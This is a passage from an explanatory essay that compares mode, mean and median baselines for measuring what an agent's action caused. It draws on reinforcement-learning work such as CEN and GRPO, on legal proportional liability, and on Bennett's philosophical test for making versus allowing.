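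The latent scores are weaker evidence than they look. The version of Corcoll and colleagues' paper that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2022, and that Mohamed reprints, adds a test of an untrained CEN with random weights. In Clusters, the untrained network scored 0.95 for the agent and 0.84 for boxes, better than the trained inverse model. Its controlled branch receives the action as an input, which already provides much information about where the agent will move. Training mattered more in Lights, where it raised the scores for buttons and lights from below 0.6 to almost 1.

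### Exploration

Mohamed's thesis tests whether CEN helps an agent explore. The agent received a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it had already seen, and either CEN or an inverse model determined which situations counted as alike. In an empty grid, the agent with the inverse model spent much of its time near walls and in corners. Several actions have the same result there, so the action is harder to guess and the model represents those places in more detail. The agent with CEN explored the grid more evenly.

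The difference was larger in a version of Clusters that gave a reward only after the agent had placed all the boxes of one colour. After 4 million steps, the agent with CEN scored about 4 and the agent with the inverse model scored about 0.5. Their best scores were about 5 and 1. An agent without a bonus couldn't solve the task after 5 million steps. The inverse model predicted actions with about 90 per cent accuracy, so poor training doesn't explain its low score.

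In a simpler task, the agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a target. CEN and the inverse model performed almost identically, and both solved the task in under a million steps, compared with more than six million without a bonus. The task had few objects for the inverse model to miss. CEN's advantage therefore seems to depend on having many objects to move, and Mohamed designed the Clusters task to provide them.

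### Trained on the mean, scored against the mode

None of these experiments compares the average with the mode, and neither do the appendices of the preprint or the published version. But the Montezuma's Revenge experiment uses both baselines. To find the correct answers, Corcoll and colleagues saved the game, tried every action from the same point and took the mode of the results as the normal effect. They then used these answers to score a network trained to predict the mean.

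The mode and the mean can disagree when the agent does nothing. For the box that only one action in five would move, standing still has an effect of 0 on the pixel under the mode baseline and −0.2 under the mean baseline. CEN marks a pixel as controlled if the effect is larger than 0.01 in either direction, so with an exact average it would mark a box that the agent hadn't touched.

CEN did make mistakes of this kind, and as training went on, it began to mark a few pixels when the agent had controlled nothing. Corcoll and colleagues note that F1 is very sensitive in these cases, because a single wrong pixel takes the score from 1 to 0. The difference between the baselines could also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate this from ordinary prediction errors. The problem wouldn't show up in the table's object scores, because that test multiplies each marked pixel by its actual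 change, which is zero for an untouched box.

The published version acknowledges that the average may describe a world that is impossible in the environment, and suggests that the mode would be "more realistic". It proposes training the network with a critic, a second network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. A critic could discourage impossible images, but this wouldn't be enough to find the mode, because rare outcomes also produce realistic images.

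### What an average can and cannot describe

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. The average of the five resulting images shows five faint agents, each a fifth as bright as the real one. This is fine if we only want to subtract the image, but not if we want to know what would have happened next. If half of the alternative actions raise a drawbridge and the other half lower it, the average bridge is half raised and no car can cross it, even though cars could have crossed in half of the cases. To avoid this error, we have to follow each alternative to the end and then average the outcomes.

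Categories cause a more basic problem, because their average depends on how we number them. If we code a traffic light as 1 for red, 2 for amber and 3 for green, the average of red and green is amber, but another coding could give a different result. We can instead record the probability of each colour. In the order red, amber, green, an even split between red and green becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5). If an action makes the light red, its effect is (1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0, 0.5) = (0.5, 0, −0.5), so the action made red more likely and green less likely. This is still an expectation baseline, but it averages probabilities instead of arbitrary codes.

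An average is also sensitive to extreme outcomes. Suppose four of five equally weighted taps release no water and the fifth floods the room with 1,000 litres. The average is 200 litres, so opening a harmless tap has an effect of −200 litres. If the baseline is instead the mode, which is 0, opening a harmless tap has no effect. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the purpose. An agent that wants to maximise its expected return must account for rare, very large rewards and losses. But it seems odd to tell someone who opened a harmless tap that they kept 200 litres of water out of the room.

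The average avoids several problems with the mode. It always has exactly one value, even when every outcome is equally common, and it needs no rounding. Averaging complete states gives the same result as averaging each variable separately. Small errors also change the average only slightly. In the earlier example with 101 actions, one wrong prediction moved the mode from zero to three metres, but it would move the average only from 1.49 to 1.51 metres.

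### Recent methods for finding what an agent controls

Some recent methods compare probabilities instead of average values. *CAIMAN* (2025) gives a robot a bonus for reaching situations in which it can influence an object. It measures this influence with a score called causal action influence, which is how much the robot's action reveals about the object's next state. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025) uses the same score and explains that it compares the probabilities of the next states under each action with their average over all possible actions, which is an expectation baseline.

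If one of three equally likely actions moves a box, the score is about 0.92 bits. If the agent is too far away to move the box, all the actions lead to the same result and the score is 0. The score measures what the agent could control in a situation, so in the first case it is about 0.92 bits even if the agent leaves the box alone. Corcoll and colleagues wanted to know what the agent actually controlled through the action it took.

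Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, calculate each action's effect on the probability of future events. Their baseline is a weighted average over the agent's possible first actions, with equal weights in the experiments. They simulate each action once, using the same random events and the same later actions, so everything the action doesn't influence cancels out before the network has to learn it.

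Chen and colleagues also show that changing the weights leaves the differences between actions unchanged. In the box example, equal weights give effects of 2, −1 and −1 metres. If staying put has a weight of 0.8 and the other two actions 0.1 each, the average falls to 0.3 metres and the effects become 2.7, −0.3 and −0.3. The effect of pushing is still three metres greater than that of staying put. An agent choosing its next action can therefore use either set of weights, but the measured effect of staying put is −1 metre with the first set and −0.3 metres with the second. In four simulated physics environments with a lot of irrelevant background change, the method ranked actions better than models that predicted the whole future.

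*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) looks for the observations that an agent can influence, without attributing effects to individual actions. The paper compares 80 runs in which the agent acts in a simple, wave-like pattern with 80 in which it acts at random. For each observation, a statistical test checks whether the average size of its changes differs between the two sets. The baseline is the average under the wave-like policy, so it is also a mean, but one taken over whole runs rather than over the alternative actions in a single situation.

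This can make a large difference when most observations are irrelevant. In the hardest version of a task with a simulated running cheetah, an agent scored 436 using only the selected observations, 63 using all of them, and 472 when the researchers told it which ones mattered. For a simulated arm, the scores were 907 with the selected observations, 8 with all of them, and 925 when the agent was told which mattered. In one walking task, however, the agent did worse with the selected observations, scoring 792 compared with 902 using all of them.

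*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) still uses the do-nothing baseline. Its example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing how the lamp behaves when someone presses a switch with how it behaves when they don't shows which property that switch controls, even if the lamp sometimes flickers by itself. This works because leaving a lamp alone rarely has consequences of its own.

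*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) compares an agent's return with the average over its possible actions, holding luck fixed. Suppose good weather adds 10 points to the return, bad weather subtracts 10, and the two are equally likely. The agent has two equally likely actions, one that adds 1 point and one that adds nothing. The average return over both weather and actions is 0.5. If the agent takes the better action in good weather, it gets 11 points, which is 10.5 above that average, but almost all of the difference is due to the weather. In the same weather, the other action would have given 10 points, so the average over actions is 10.5 and the action's effect is 0.5.

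To make this comparison, a model has to edit what happened instead of predicting a new future. Kim and colleagues train such models on pairs of simulations with the same random events. When no pairs are available, they use an ordinary predictive model to infer the random events behind an observation and then change only the action. They prove that learning to edit can be easier than learning to make a full prediction when the environment is more complicated than the effects of the agent's actions. They give the example of a planet with three suns, where it is easier to work out whether taking shelter a day earlier would have helped if you already know how the suns moved.

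## Which effects each baseline counts as caused

A change that would follow every possible action, such as the demon's own step, is part of both the most common outcome and the average outcome, so it doesn't count as the agent's effect under either baseline. More generally, adding the same amount to every outcome raises the mode and the average by that amount, so the effects don't change.

The same cancellation occurs in the training of language models. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a model answers each question several times. Each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and its credit is that reward minus the group's average. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every answer gets zero credit, and subtracting the mode would also give zero. In a training run on school maths problems with four answers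 per question, 69 per cent of groups were all correct or all wrong. Zero is a fair measure of how much the choice of answer mattered in these groups, but the model learns nothing from it.

Switching baselines or changing the weights doesn't alter the differences between actions, so their ranking stays the same. It changes only which outcome counts as zero, which determines which actions had an effect and whether that effect was an increase or a decrease.

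### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose a panel has 100 equally weighted buttons. A share p of them turn on a lamp, and the rest do nothing. The outcome is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark.

The expectation baseline is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Pressing a working button therefore has an effect of 1 − p, and pressing a dead one has an effect of 0 − p = −p. If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, neither effect is zero, so even a dead button has an effect on the lamp. The effects cancel when we add them up, counting each kind of button by its share:

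p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

Under the modal baseline, only the less common outcome counts as an effect, with a magnitude of 1. If p is below one half, the baseline is 0, so a working button has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1 and a dead button has none. If p is above one half, the baseline is 1, so a working button has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0 and a dead button has an effect of 0 − 1 = −1.

| Share of working buttons (p) | Expectation baseline | Effect of a working button | Effect of a dead button | Modal baseline | Effect of a working button | Effect of a dead button |
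|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | +0.51 | −0.49 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | +0.49 | −0.51 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The distance between the two baselines is p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. It is close to zero when almost all the buttons do the same thing and largest when the buttons are evenly divided.

Suppose an electrician repairs two dead buttons overnight, raising p from 0.49 to 0.51. An agent presses the same working button before and after the repair, and the lamp comes on both times. The effect of pressing it falls from 0.51 to 0.49 when measured against the average, and from 1 to 0 when measured against the mode. Under the mode baseline, pressing a dead button also goes from having no effect to keeping the lamp dark.

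Any yes-or-no answer to whether a lit lamp is normal must change at some value of p. Near that value, a small error in estimating p can reverse the answer, as in the earlier example with 101 actions.

With only two possible outcomes, the median is the same as the mode, apart from ties, so training methods that subtract the median have the same switch. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, point out that with yes-or-no rewards, such a method learns only from correct answers on problems the model solves at most half the time, and only from wrong answers on problems it solves more often. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, make the switch adjustable by subtracting a quantile other than the median. Their parameter K puts the switch at a success rate of 1 − K, so K = 0.4 moves it from one half to 0.6, where it is just as abrupt.

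The expectation baseline avoids the jump, but for yes-or-no outcomes it gives an action a nonzero effect whenever some alternative would have led to the other outcome. If we ignore the sizes and signs of these effects, the baseline is equivalent to the test that Corcoll and colleagues rejected as too broad because it counts everything the agent could have changed.

### The bomb

In the bomb scene, the agent loses one unit of health if it stays or moves left, and none if it moves right. If the three actions have equal weight, the average change in health is (−1 − 1 + 0) / 3 = −2/3. Relative to this average, staying has an effect of −1 − (−2/3) = −1/3, and moving right has an effect of 0 − (−2/3) = +2/3. The most common change is −1, so relative to the mode, staying has no effect and moving right has an effect of +1.

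Adding two more safe actions, such as ducking behind a wall and running away, raises the average to −2/5 and the mode to 0.

| Available actions | Action taken | Change in health | Effect against the average | Effect against the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful, one safe | Stay or move left | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Two harmful, one safe | Move right | 0 | +2/3 | +1 |
| Two harmful, three safe | Stay or move left | −1 | −3/5 | −1 |
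| Two harmful, three safe | Any safe action | 0 | +2/5 | 0 |

Corcoll and colleagues use the scene to argue that an agent can affect its health by staying where it is. The averaging formula does give staying an effect, but only −1/3, a third of the lost unit. It also gives moving right an effect twice as large, even though the agent's health doesn't change. Someone who says "staying made the agent lose a unit of health" is comparing the injury with being safe, which would give −1 for staying and 0 for moving right. Neither baseline produces those numbers with three actions, but the mode does with five, because safety is then the most common outcome.

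Under the modal baseline, the wall's presence decides whether staying had any effect. This seems strange when the agent stays and never thinks of the wall, since the bomb, the injury and the escape route to the right are the same in both versions.

With the average as the baseline, the effect changes more gradually with the number of safe actions. If k of n equally weighted actions are safe, the average change is −(n − k)/n, and staying has an effect of −1 + (n − k)/n = −k/n. The size of the effect is the share of actions that would have avoided the injury, so it measures how likely the agent would have been to avoid it by choosing at random. This is reasonable to measure, but it may not match our judgement of the agent's choice. If one action in a hundred is safe, staying has an effect of only −0.01, even if the safe action is to walk through an open door marked "exit". To make the effect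 larger, we would have to give the safe action more weight.

### What each baseline minimises

We can also choose a baseline by deciding which effects we want to keep small. Suppose five equally weighted actions move a box 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 metres. The mode is 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 3. The table shows the effects that remain after subtracting each baseline.

| Baseline | Effects of the five actions | Number of nonzero effects | Sum of absolute effects | Sum of squared effects |
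|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 0 m | 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 | **3** | 15 | 117 |
| Median, 1 m | −1, −1, 0, 3, 9 | 4 | **14** | 92 |
| Mean, 3 m | −3, −3, −2, 1, 7 | 5 | 16 | **72** |

The bold numbers are the lowest that any baseline could achieve.

An action has no effect if its outcome equals the baseline, so using the mode, the most common outcome, as the baseline leaves the fewest actions with an effect. If the actions have different weights, the mode minimises the total weight of the actions with an effect. If those weights are the probabilities that an agent picks each action, the mode is the baseline under which the agent's actions have an effect least often.

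Raising the baseline slightly reduces its distance from every higher outcome and increases its distance from every lower outcome by the same amount. The total distance falls as long as more of the weight lies above the baseline than below it, so it stops falling when the baseline reaches the median.

The mean minimises squared effects for the same reason that squared error leads CEN's normal branch to predict the average. A formula in *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) also gives the cost of using any other baseline b. If Y is the outcome of an action chosen according to the weights, then:

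E[(Y − b)²] = (E[Y] − b)² + Var(Y)

The variance, Var(Y), doesn't depend on the baseline, so using the mode instead of the mean increases the average squared effect by the squared distance between them. In the table, that distance is three metres, which adds 3² = 9 to the average, or 45 to the sum over five actions. This accounts for the difference between 72 and 117.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note that many different losses lead to the mean or the median. For countable outcomes, however, the loss that scores every error as 1 is essentially the only one that leads to the mode. The mode is therefore the best baseline if we want few effects, whatever their size, and an effect of a millimetre matters as much as an effect of a kilometre. If large effects matter more than small ones, some other baseline will do better.

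The mean has the opposite weakness, because one extreme outcome can move it past many ordinary ones, as the flooding tap did. Kim (2026) found in *MC-GRPO* that this causes problems when a language model gives only a few answers to each question. Suppose three answers score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is 0.4, so the 0.5 answer gets a credit of +0.1. If a fourth answer scores 1, the mean rises to 0.55 and the 0.5 answer's credit falls to −0.05. The median rises only from 0.4 to 0.45, so the 0.5 answer would still get positive credit if the median were the baseline.

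Kim counted how often the sign of a credit based on two, four or eight answers differed from the sign based on 128 answers. The signs differed most often with two or four answers, and less often with medians than with means. The more signs Kim deliberately reversed during training, the less accurate the model became. In this setting, the mean of a few answers is a poor estimate of the mean of many. If we know all the alternatives and their weights, though, a negative effect correctly shows that the action produced less than the average.

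### Ignoring small effects

We can shorten the list of average-based effects by ignoring those no larger than a threshold T. In the lamp example, buttons with the more common result have an effect whose size is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the others have an effect whose size is the larger of the two. The threshold therefore leaves exactly the actions that the modal baseline picks out if

min(p, 1 − p) ≤ T < max(p, 1 − p)

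A threshold of 0.5 satisfies this for every p except one half. It also gives the same answers as the mode in the bomb scene. With three actions, only moving right passes, with an effect of +2/3. With five, only staying and moving left pass, each with an effect of −3/5. But this threshold also brings back the sudden jump at one half, because applying it amounts to checking which outcome is in the majority.

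With other thresholds, the average agrees with the mode only when the outcomes are lopsided enough. At T = 0.2, the two give the same list if p is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Between these values, every button counts as having an effect. At T = 0.6, no button counts as having an effect if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. This could be useful for someone who would rather give no answer than rely on a narrow majority.

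CEN's threshold of 0.01 is too low to give the same results as the mode baseline in most small sets of actions. Even if only one of twenty equally weighted actions changes a pixel from 0 to 1, each of the other nineteen has an effect of −0.05 on that pixel, which exceeds the threshold in magnitude. The threshold can remove small prediction errors, but it would have to be much higher to remove the effects of untaken alternatives.

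The right threshold also depends on the units. If an outcome is either 0 or some amount d, the effects and the limits on T are all multiplied by d. With the five taps, one of which releases 1,000 litres, opening a harmless tap has an effect of −200 litres and opening the one that releases water has an effect of +800, so T can be anywhere from 200 litres to just under 800. For a box that one of five actions moves three metres, the range is from 0.6 to just under 2.4 metres. A program that tracks both water and boxes needs a separate threshold for each, or has to rescale the outcomes first.

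With more than two possible outcomes, there may be no suitable threshold. For the box that moves 0, 0, 1, 4 or 10 metres, only the last three actions have an effect relative to the mode. Relative to the mean of 3 metres, the four-metre push has an effect of +1 metre, while the two actions that leave the box in place each have an effect of −3 metres. Any threshold low enough to count the four-metre push therefore also counts the two actions that don't move the box.

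If effects smaller than some tolerance c don't matter, we can choose the baseline that leaves the fewest effects larger than c. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) considers a loss of 1 for any error larger than c and 0 for any smaller error. The best prediction, and so the baseline, is then the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that contains the most probability. For the same box and a c of half a metre, the interval from 0 to 1 contains three of the five outcomes, so the baseline is 0.5 metres. Only the pushes of four and ten metres then count as effects. With the mode as the baseline, the one-metre push would count as well.

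### A short list or a graded measure

CEHRL needs a short list of effects because it uses them as goals. The component that learns which effects are possible doesn't receive the agent's situation or available actions as input, so picking up a ball has to have the same effect value in every situation. Relative to the mode, that value is always +1 as long as most actions don't pick up the ball. Relative to the average, it is +0.8 where one of five actions would pick up the ball and +0.6 where two would, and the program would have to learn that these are the same achievement. With the average, any other object within reach would also have a small negative effect, so the goal of picking up a ball would include not having pushed the box beside it.

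Either baseline works for choosing actions if we know the effects exactly. The choice is less straightforward when learning from a limited number of attempts. Wu and colleagues got better results on maths competition problems after replacing the mean with a quantile, even though a graded measure gives every attempt some credit. With the quantile, about 80 per cent of the model's answers received no credit, which concentrated the training on rare successes and the remaining failures.

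Decugis and colleagues still recommend starting with credits that balance, as credits measured against the mean do. In their experiments, giving more weight to successes made the model's probabilities collapse onto fewer options, and giving more weight to failures spread them out. They suggest adding weight to failures only if the probabilities become too concentrated.

A graded measure has a clearer advantage when we add up effects over many cases. Pelled (2021), in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, discusses a doctor who negligently fails to diagnose a patient's cancer in time. The patient dies, but would have had a 30 per cent chance of surviving with a prompt diagnosis. Under the usual civil standard, the doctor pays nothing, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Under proportional liability, the doctor pays for 30 per cent of the harm. If the chance had been 70 per cent,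 the doctor would pay for all the harm under the usual standard and 70 per cent of it under proportional liability.

The two baselines give these same figures. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the effect of the late diagnosis in the first case is 0 with the mode as baseline and −0.3 with the expectation. In the second case, it is −1 with the mode and −0.7 with the expectation.

Suppose a hundred patients die after such mistakes, each having lost a 30 per cent chance of survival. On average, the mistakes killed 30 of them. Under proportional liability, doctors pay for the equivalent of 30 deaths, but under the usual standard they pay for none. If each patient had instead lost a 70 per cent chance, doctors would pay for the equivalent of 70 deaths under proportional liability and for all 100 under the usual standard. Pelled concludes that proportional liability gives doctors better incentives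 when nobody can know what would have happened.

Common-law scholars usually defend the all-or-nothing standard by arguing that it minimises the number of wrong decisions, as the mode does when used as a prediction. Pelled prefers this standard when both parties know the facts but the court doesn't. An unlikely but extreme story influences an all-or-nothing decision less than it influences an average, so the parties gain more by presenting a convincing account, and the truth is generally easier to prove than a lie.

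Pelled argues that when there are many possible outcomes, the usual standard leads to the median rather than the mode. The example is a five-year-old whose injuries will prevent any future work. Any exact income the child might have earned is very unlikely, so none is more likely than not. But the child would probably have earned more than any given amount below the median, and less than any given amount above it. Proportional liability leads to the mean instead, which is higher than the median if a few people earn very large incomes.

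Nobody can know what the child would have earned, so Pelled's argument about incentives favours the mean. Pelled also considers corrective justice, the view that private law should put right the wrong one person has done to another, and concludes that on this view courts should use the median.

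## Which alternatives are included and how much each one weighs

Both baselines summarise the outcomes of a list of actions, so they depend on which actions are on the list and how much weight each one has. Corcoll and Vicente count every action once. The advantage function weights each action by how often the agent takes it. Schaffer describes courts as comparing what the defendant did only with lawful conduct, which gives unlawful actions no weight.

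These weightings can give very different answers about the same action. For example, a factory fills a tank with waste every day. The manager can treat the waste or discharge it into the river, and discharges it on 95 per cent of days. The outcome is 1 if the river is polluted and 0 if it stays clean. The table shows the effect of discharging the waste on one day.

| Source of the weights | Weight on discharging | Modal baseline | Effect against the mode | Expectation baseline | Effect against the average |
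|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both actions | 0.5 | none (tie) | undefined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The manager's own policy | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A rule against discharging | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the manager's own policy, pollution is the normal outcome, so discharging the waste has no effect relative to the mode and an effect of 0.05 relative to the average. The effect relative to the average shrinks as the manager pollutes more often, falling to 0.01 if the manager discharges waste on 99 per cent of days.

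Over 100 typical days, the 95 discharges have a total effect of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the five clean days have a total effect of 5 × (−0.95) = −4.75. The sum is zero, as it always is when the weights come from the agent's own policy, so we can't use these weights to measure how much pollution the factory causes. We can use them to measure how a particular day differed from the manager's usual day, which is useful for changing the habit. Treating the waste, for example, has an effect of −0.95, a large improvement on what the manager normally does.

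Weights taken from norms give the answer that most people living downstream would want, but a rule often permits several actions. Suppose the factory is permitted to release up to 10 tonnes of waste, and it can release nothing, 10 tonnes or, illegally, 100 tonnes. The rule excludes the illegal release from the baseline but doesn't determine how to weight the other two options. If they are weighted equally, the average is 5 tonnes, so the illegal release has an effect of 95 tonnes, but the two options tie for the mode. Gilboa's suggestion of averaging over the reasonable courses of conduct in a negligence case works in the same way. Some settings, such as an agent pushing a box around a grid, also have no norms from which to take weights.

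Equal weights require a list of separate actions but no information about habits or rules. There may be many ways to draw up that list.

### Counting the action that was taken

The baselines so far have included the action the agent actually took. We could instead leave that action out of the baseline and compare it only with the other actions, which seems closer to asking what would have happened otherwise.

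For the average, the two methods are related by a simple formula. Let w be the weight of the action taken, a, and let M be the average outcome of the other actions, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. The baseline that includes a is w × Y(a) + (1 − w) × M, so:

effect = Y(a) − w × Y(a) − (1 − w) × M = (1 − w) × (Y(a) − M)

The expression Y(a) − M is the effect measured against the other actions alone. Including the action taken multiplies this effect by 1 − w, which makes it smaller without changing its sign. For the factory, the other action leaves the river clean, so the effect is 1 if we exclude the discharge. If we include the discharge with a weight of 0.95, the effect is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. For the box, including the push reduces its effect from 3 metres to 2/3 × 3 = 2 metres.

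Leaving out the action taken gives every action a different baseline, which can change their ranking. Suppose an agent can earn 10, 9 or 0 points and chooses these options with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 6.4 points, so earning 10 has an effect of 3.6 and earning 9 has an effect of 2.6. If we leave out the action taken, we compare the 10-point option with an average of 6, which gives an effect of 4. We compare the 9-point option with an average of 2.5, which gives an effect of 6.5, so it looks better than the 10-point option even though it earns less. An agent choosing between actions should therefore use one baseline for all of them.

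With the mode, leaving out the action taken can change the answer completely. If we include the discharge, pollution is the most common outcome, so the discharge counts as having no effect. If we leave it out, the only remaining outcome is a clean river, and the discharge accounts for all the pollution. The modal baseline changes when the actual outcome leads the next most common one by less than the weight of the action taken. If there are many equally weighted actions, the two outcomes must be almost tied for this to happen, but if the action taken is a strong habit, its weight can exceed even a large lead.

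### When the training data supply the weights

Corcoll and colleagues define CEN's baseline with an equation that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. But CEN's normal branch learns an average over the actions in its training examples, so each action's weight depends on how often it appears there. When the examples come from random actions, the weights are roughly equal. In the exploration experiments, however, Corcoll and colleagues trained CEN on the exploring agent's experience, so the actions the agent took more often weighed more.

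Weighting actions by how often the agent takes them can make a skilled agent appear to control less. With five equally weighted actions, pushing the box had a controlled effect of 0.8 on a pixel. Once the agent has learned to push the box 95 per cent of the time, the normal branch should predict 0.95 of the change, leaving a controlled effect of 0.05. If the agent pushes it more than 99 per cent of the time, the effect falls below CEN's threshold of 0.01, and CEN would stop marking the box as controlled.

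Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that CEN needs varied examples, ideally from random actions, but say the same is true of any model that predicts the results of actions. CEN has a further problem, though. An ordinary model predicts the results of rare actions poorly because it was trained on too few examples of them, and more data would correct this. More data from the same agent wouldn't correct CEN's normal branch, because the branch would just learn the average for that agent's habits more accurately.

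One way to restore equal weights is to weight each example by 1 divided by the probability that the agent chose that action. An action with a probability of 0.001 would then count 950 times as much per example as one with a probability of 0.95. The baseline would depend heavily on a few rare examples, so collecting some random actions separately may work better.

### Near-copies of the same action

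Equal weights have a different weakness, which is that both baselines change when we describe the same push more finely, just as they did at the start when we gave the agent extra ways to push the box. If we divide stepping left into "left foot first" and "right foot first", the average rises from 1 metre to 1.5 and the mode goes from 0 to a tie, even though nothing about the agent or the box has changed.

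Weights based on the agent's policy avoid this problem as long as the baseline includes the action taken, because the probabilities of the two versions add up to the original probability, as with the commuter's two train lines.

But the problem returns if we leave out only the action taken. Suppose the factory has two identical pipes and the manager uses each on 47.5 per cent of days. After a discharge through the first pipe, the remaining actions are using the second pipe and treating the waste, with weights of 0.475 and 0.05. Their average outcome is 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90, so the discharge has an effect of about 0.10 instead of 1. It has no effect relative to the mode, which is now using the second pipe. The manager could appear to cause less pollution just by installing another pipe. To prevent this, we have to leave out every way of discharging the waste, which means deciding which actions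 count as the same.

### Counting the ways an agent could move

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett faced this counting problem when he tried to explain the difference between making something happen and allowing it to happen. Under his test, which reached its final form in *The Act Itself* (1995), an agent allowed a result if most of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to it, and made it happen if only a few would have.

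Woollard's *Most Ways I could Move* explains the test using two of Bennett's examples. In the first, an agent pushes a vehicle standing on a slope, and it rolls over a cliff. Very few of the agent's possible movements would have pushed it, so the agent made the vehicle fall. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and the agent could stop it by putting a rock in its way but doesn't. Very few movements would have put the rock there, and all the others would have let the vehicle fall, so the agent allowed it to fall.

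A modal baseline that weights every movement equally divides the two cases in the same way. The vehicle normally survives in the first case, so the push has an effect, but it normally falls in the second, so failing to move the rock has no effect. Bennett still holds that what happened to the vehicle depended on the agent's behavior in both cases, and he uses the count only to determine the kind of dependence. This suggests a more cautious reading of the modal baseline, in which an effect of zero can mean that the agent allowed something to happen.

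Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, also requires one group of movements to be much larger than the other. If the two groups are nearly equal in size, his test gives no answer, whereas the modal baseline is set by even the narrowest majority.

There are infinitely many ways to move an arm, so we can't count them. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) instead gives two descriptions of a movement the same share of the possibilities if they are equally specific. His example is drifting north-east at five miles an hour and drifting south-west at seven, each specified to within the same margins. Every way of moving the rock into the vehicle's path can then be paired with a very similar movement that misses the vehicle. These near misses have the same share of the possibilities as the successful movements, but they are only a tiny part of all the movements that fail to stop the vehicle.

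Woollard argues that this method can contradict itself. "The agent's head moves up" and "the agent's head moves down" look equally specific, but many more whole-body movements may lower the head than raise it. Pairing individual movements doesn't work either, because infinite sets of very different sizes can be paired completely. For example, we can match every number on an endless line with a number between 0 and 1.

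Woollard's own method describes a movement by how far each muscle stretches or contracts at every moment. The distance between two movements depends on how much these lengths differ over time. To compare two sets of movements, we cover each with balls of the same radius, where a ball contains all the movements within that distance of its centre. One set is larger if covering it takes more balls whenever the radius is small enough.

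This makes it possible to compare infinite sets, but near-copies still count separately. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can make only three movements: leaving his finger where it is, pressing it down, and pressing it down slightly further. Either press activates a button that calls a nurse. Two of the three movements therefore call the nurse, so Bennett's test seems to imply that he merely allowed the nurse to be called. A large ball would cover both presses, but Woollard's definition depends on what happens as the balls become very small, and then each press needs its own. Woollard instead suggests looking more carefully at which movements count as possible.

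Even a precise measure of size can give strange results. In *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, Pruss (2020) considers a person who can move across a flat surface in any direction, up to a top speed of M. The possible velocities form a disc of radius M. Those up to half the top speed form a smaller disc with a quarter of the area, because π(M/2)² = πM²/4. Moving faster than half one's top speed therefore takes up three quarters of the possibilities, so it counts as the negative option, which Bennett associates with allowing.

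The objection still works if Bennett requires a majority larger than three quarters, because moving faster than a tenth of one's top speed takes up 99 per cent of the disc. Both figures depend on including direction. If we ignored direction and gave equal weight to equal ranges of speed, moving faster than half one's top speed would take up exactly half the possibilities.

Bennett doubts that we should count movements at all, and illustrates this with three ways of depriving a poor village of a thousand dollars. In the first, someone takes the money from the village through a lawsuit. In the second, a donor's accountant is about to send the money by mistake, and the donor tells the accountant not to. In the third, the donor doesn't give anything. Telling the accountant to stop requires a fairly specific movement, so Bennett's test groups the second case with the lawsuit. If we instead list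 what the donor could do with the money, such as investing it, building a swimming pool or giving it to the village, the second and third cases are both ways of keeping it. Bennett finds this grouping natural but couldn't turn it into a general rule.

### When only staying still produces the result

Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, says the chief criticism of his test concerns cases in which the result happens only if the agent doesn't move. In his version, Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust floating in the air. If he stays perfectly still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, with important consequences. If he moves at all, the circuit will stay open. Almost all of Henry's possible movements keep it open, so the test implies that by sitting still he makes it close. Many critics think it is obvious that he only allows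 it to close.

Bennett could have avoided the objection by leaving stillness out of the set of alternatives, but he rejects this in *Morality and Consequences*. Henry can be responsible for the circuit closing, so an account of responsibility has to include stillness, the only option that closes it.

Bennett replies that the critics have generalised from ordinary cases. Staying still usually has the same result as most other things a person could do. For example, someone who stands motionless while a vehicle rolls towards a cliff is doing one of the many things that fail to stop it. People therefore come to associate stillness with allowing, even in a rare case where stillness is almost the only way to get a result. Bennett also asks us to imagine that Henry sweats and strains to stay still because he wants the circuit to close. It then seems more natural to say that he makes it close.

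This change to the story is persuasive, but it doesn't clearly support counting movements. The number of movements that would keep the circuit open is the same whether Henry is comfortable or straining, but sitting still is easier when he is comfortable. If we gave more weight to easier options, a comfortable Henry would normally close the circuit and a straining Henry normally wouldn't, which fits both reactions. Bennett considered using difficulty or probability to measure the possibilities but couldn't make either work satisfactorily.

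The straining Henry also fits a rival account by the philosopher Alan Donagan. Instead of counting alternatives, Donagan uses only the one in which the agent exercises no agency at all. If Henry has a terrible itch that would make him move unless he resisted it, the circuit would have stayed open without his effort, so he makes it close. If he is relaxed, the circuit would have closed anyway, so he allows it to close.

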